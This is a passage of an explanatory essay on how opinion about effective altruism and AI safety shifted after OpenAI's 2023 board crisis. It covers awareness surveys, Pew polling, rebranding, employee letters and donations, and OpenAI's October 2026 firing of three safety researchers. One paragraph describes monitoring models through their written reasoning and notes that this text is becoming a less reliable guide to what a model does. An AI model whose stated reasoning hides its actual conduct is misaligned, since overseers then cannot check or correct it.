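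Critics on the left also attacked the movement's wealth. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced effective altruism because it justified hoarding money and power. Trump's allies, by contrast, feared that the movement would hold the industry back. Four weeks earlier, the Pentagon had presented it as a threat to American dominance in AI.

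OpenAI and Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, which adds a financial side to the complaint that safety groups are too close to AI companies. If safety groups come to depend on that money, their budgets will rise and fall with the value of the companies they are supposed to watch, and a law that slowed those companies down could reduce the funding of the groups that campaigned for it. The pledges give anyone who shares Williams's suspicion a reason to want stricter rules written by people who hold no shares in the companies, whereas Sacks wanted less regulation because he distrusted the motives of people who asked for it.

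## Whether opinion changed among the public, safety advocates and AI company staff

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism when OpenAI's board fired Altman, and few seem to have learned of it from the crisis. If the firing was a turning point, it was for a much smaller group of investors, officials, advocates and researchers who argue about AI safety. Surveys measure public opinion fairly well but hardly cover this group, so the best evidence about people in the field is what they call themselves, what they have signed and where they have given money.

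### Awareness of effective altruism before and after the firing

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to the effective altruism movement, surveyed 6,130 American adults in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. It published the results as *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* and has repeated the survey several times since, including about six weeks before the firing.

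Asking people only whether they have heard of something overstates awareness. In 2025, 8% of respondents claimed to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term that Rethink Priorities had made up. Rethink Priorities therefore asked people who picked effective altruism from the list and thought they understood it to explain it in their own words, and graded the explanations by a looser and a stricter standard. The stricter one required a clear reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to someone associated with the movement. References to scandals counted, so a respondent who knew the movement only through Bankman-Fried could have passed, and so, probably, could one who knew it only through the OpenAI board.

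| Fieldwork | American adults surveyed | Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | Passed the looser check | Passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

The October 2023 figures come from a Rethink Priorities forum post, read aloud on the podcast The Nonlinear Library. Rethink Priorities described them as roughly in line with polling since May 2022, so the April 2022 estimates may be higher because the marking was more generous, rather than because the figures really fell afterwards.

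Public awareness of effective altruism did not rise between October 2023 and the following summer, even though the OpenAI crisis put it in the headlines for days. The looser estimate went from 3% (margin of error 1.7% to 4.4%) to between 1% and 2%. But one percentage point of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, so a survey of this kind could miss every congressional aide and venture capitalist who learned the term that November.

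Most people who can describe effective altruism like it. *Pulse 2024* found that in summer 2024 opinion was 51% positive and 38% negative among those who met the stricter standard for describing it, and 70% positive and 22% negative among those who met the looser one. In early 2025, between 65% and 70% were positive on either standard. The apparent recovery on the stricter standard is not reliable, because only about fifty people, less than 1% of 5,600, met it. People who can define effective altruism also surely include many who already support it.

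Rethink Priorities found some sign that FTX had hurt the movement. Among people who met the stricter standard, those who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The gap was almost as large on the looser standard. FTX may not have caused the gap, since people who follow business scandals may differ from others in many ways. The survey did not ask about Altman's firing, so it offers no similar comparison for the OpenAI crisis. The researchers classed OpenAI as an organisation related to effective altruism, partly because some of its directors were reportedly motivated by the movement's principles, but it is unknown how many respondents made that connection themselves.

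Awareness of FTX also fell three points between summer 2024 and early 2025, to 16% of Americans, while awareness of OpenAI rose seven points to 62%. About as many people had heard of Bankman-Fried (20%) as of Altman (18%).

The researchers also showed a short description of effective altruism to people who did not know it. The text began with evidence and cost-effective charity and mentioned AI only at the end, as an example of a long-term risk. In 2024, 64% reacted positively and 9% negatively. In 2025, 57% reacted positively and 7% negatively, and more people were neutral. The fall in positive reactions was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Neither the FTX collapse nor the firing happened between the two surveys, so neither is a likely cause. The 2025 survey took place while the Trump administration was dismantling USAID, the foreign-aid agency. That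 may have made Republicans less favourable to a movement described as helping the global poor, though this is a guess.

All of these surveys predate 2026, when Hegseth and then the Pentagon's social media accounts attacked effective altruism by name. If awareness of effective altruism has risen sharply since then, these attacks by Trump's officials are a more likely reason than the OpenAI board crisis.

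### Concern about AI

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked samples of about 5,000 to 11,000 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It had risen to 52% by August 2023, and was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

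Nearly all of the change in Pew's figures therefore happened before the firing, in the months when ChatGPT spread and the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. The crisis had no visible effect on them. Pew's question covers jobs and misinformation as much as catastrophe, so the answers reveal little about what people think of safety advocates. They are still fair evidence against the idea that the public stopped taking caution about AI seriously because of what happened at OpenAI.

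Public demand for regulation also survived. In August 2024, nine months after the firing, 58% of American adults told Pew that they worried more about the government not going far enough in regulating AI than about it going too far. Californians supported SB 1047 by a wide margin that year when polled with wording that both sides had agreed on. Legislators who turned against safety proposals after 2023 were not following public opinion, though they may have been listening to donors or colleagues.

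### Changes of name and label

Safety advocates have increasingly avoided the label "effective altruism", although it is hard to say how much of this is due to the OpenAI crisis. Anthropic's leaders are the best-known example. After Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell played down the connection in *Wired* in 2025, a user of the EA Forum complained that the company was not being "consistently candid" about it, borrowing the phrase that OpenAI's board had used about Altman. The complaint came from inside the movement, whose members had reason to resent former allies for distancing themselves from it.

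Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, two years after the firing. It said it changed its name because it was working more with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. That explanation is believable, since the funder had begun to direct more money for other people, but it was also convenient to lose a name that had appeared in so many unfriendly articles. The change gave little protection, because critics such as Wang traced grants to Coefficient Giving instead.

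Abi Olvera, who was a diplomat when she attended effective altruism's 2017 conference, defended the movement in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (October 2026). She wrote that much of the movement was staying silent while the administration and the press singled it out. She also thought that AI safety was in practice becoming a separate movement. It has its own training programmes, and many of the people who join care about AI but have no particular interest in effective altruism, so they are being accurate when they refuse the label.

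But many of the people Olvera knows in the field would rather not be called "AI safety" either. They work on computer chips, export controls or cybersecurity, and some may find the term too vague for their work. Others presumably do not want to be mistaken for what she calls a loud minority, who think AI is more likely than not to kill everyone. After many conversations, she suspects that more of that minority privately believe in a smaller risk and express certainty to spur action. This is only one person's impression, but if she is right, it supports the charge of fear-mongering better than anything Sacks offered when he accused Anthropic of it.

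When advocates are asked about their affiliations, a denial gives a suspicious reader little reason to change their mind, because an organisation would deny a connection whether or not it had something to hide. A denial that is narrower than the question, or that someone contradicts, gives the reader a new reason for suspicion. OpenAI's claim in November 2023 that none of its directors were effective altruists had this effect within a week.

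OpenAI had the same experience in 2026 over its links to Leading the Future, the super PAC that Greg Brockman was funding. Transformer reported that employees had been raising concerns for weeks and pressed Chris Lehane about the links at a tense meeting in May. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon previewed a post on the subject for staff on 1 June. OpenAI then publicly denied donating to super PACs and promised to be open about it if that changed. Staff were pleased with the post. But someone working for the super PAC had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say", and the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused the company of "outright lies" about its part in creating the super PAC.

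OpenAI's statement denying donations may have been entirely true, but it could not settle whether the company influenced and benefited from what its president paid for, which was what its critics were asking.

Openness also has drawbacks. Open Philanthropy itself disclosed Christiano's shared house, and The Citizens later cited it as evidence of cronyism. An advocate who saw this might reasonably decide to disclose less next time. But the disclosure also meant that nobody could present the shared house as a secret a reporter had uncovered, and readers could judge for themselves how much it mattered.

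### OpenAI's employees after 2023

About 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Later events make it doubtful that this was a judgment against the safety-minded directors, as many outsiders took it to be. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to side with their competitor and refuse the same demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

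By July 2026, seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to counter the network backed by Brockman, the company's president (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). They gave an average of about $31,000 each, a large sum for an individual, but their total was less than 1% of the $25 million the Brockmans had given. The following month, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' political giving was similar to that of their main competitor, Anthropic.

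The July letter from employees of the leading laboratories, "Pacing the Frontier", attracted far more of them. It was milder than some of its critics suggested. Fortune (2026) described it as asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed said that 394 OpenAI employees had signed it.

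Several signatories would have surprised people who had followed the story since 2023. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned in protest on the night of Altman's firing and was now chief scientist, and Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047's drafters who had since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. The company's chief research officer and its head of safety also signed. Pachocki's resignation and his signature are consistent if, as Jan Leike apparently did, he objected in 2023 to how the board treated Altman rather than to its worries about AI.

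Employees risked little by signing, because they were agreeing in public with the chief scientist and, more or less, with the chief executive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. The 394 people who signed were also a much smaller share of OpenAI in 2026 than the 747 had been in 2023, because the company had grown to several thousand. Most of them had not been there for the crisis, so the comparison is largely between two different groups of people.

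The dispute over Brockman's donations was a better test, because the staff wanted something an executive did not want to give. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he and his wife had originally promised Leading the Future $50 million. At the end of September he told employees that he had no plans to pay the second half. He called the super PAC "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The staff who made him stop funding this campaign against safety legislation in 2026 included some who had helped to bring him back in 2023, when they forced out directors who distrusted a fast-moving chief executive.

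### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, the day after news of Brockman's retreat, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager who had coined the term "pacing", later used in the July letter. In its first statement, quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and "breaking the trust essential to our work".

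A week later the three replied with a four-page letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It was mainly about OpenAI's dealings with outside experts. The company had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to examine the Hugging Face incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X. He said OpenAI had told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that a security guard had walked him out.

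Balesni's case was slightly different. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Balesni hoped the laboratories would agree not to build models that nobody could monitor. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from anything he shared. He wrote that in his exit call, OpenAI said he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

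Wang said OpenAI's complaint against her was about an executive's email account. She had access to it for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. All three denied giving The Information the material for a September article about OpenAI's latest Astra model. They also mentioned rumours about a memo to the board, which they said nobody had raised with them.

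OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR, which reported both sides, that each of the three had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

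The disagreement depends largely on how clear the rules were. OpenAI called its policies clear, but the three wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Repeated breaches of clear rules would be an ordinary reason to dismiss someone who handles secrets, whatever their opinions about AI. But if the three are right, OpenAI punished people for misjudging rules it had not yet set. The three say OpenAI did not tell them in writing what they had done. It could have done so even if it had legal reasons not to publish personnel files. Balesni publicly invited the company to provide this explanation and predicted that it would refuse, because he thought the stated reason was a pretext.

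Like the board they had defeated in 2023, OpenAI's managers had now removed people for a breach of trust, given no examples and asked everyone else to believe them. In their 2023 letter, staff had complained about the lack of written evidence against Altman, and Korbak made the same complaint about his own case. He and his colleagues ended their letter with the slogan that employees had posted in support of Altman, "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

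This time employees did not threaten to resign en masse. The loss of three colleagues did not endanger every employee's shares, as Altman's dismissal had, and any employee who believed the three would also have had reason to keep quiet. According to the letter, current staff had become afraid to speak. Outside the company, a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) contrasted Altman's calls for slower development with the dismissal of people hired to keep the public safe.

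OpenAI did not mention effective altruism in its published defence, although it could easily have done so. METR began as part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and reporters had been describing the center's links to Open Philanthropy since 2023. But OpenAI had invited METR in, and Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation the month before. The company said it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including continued access for outside evaluators.
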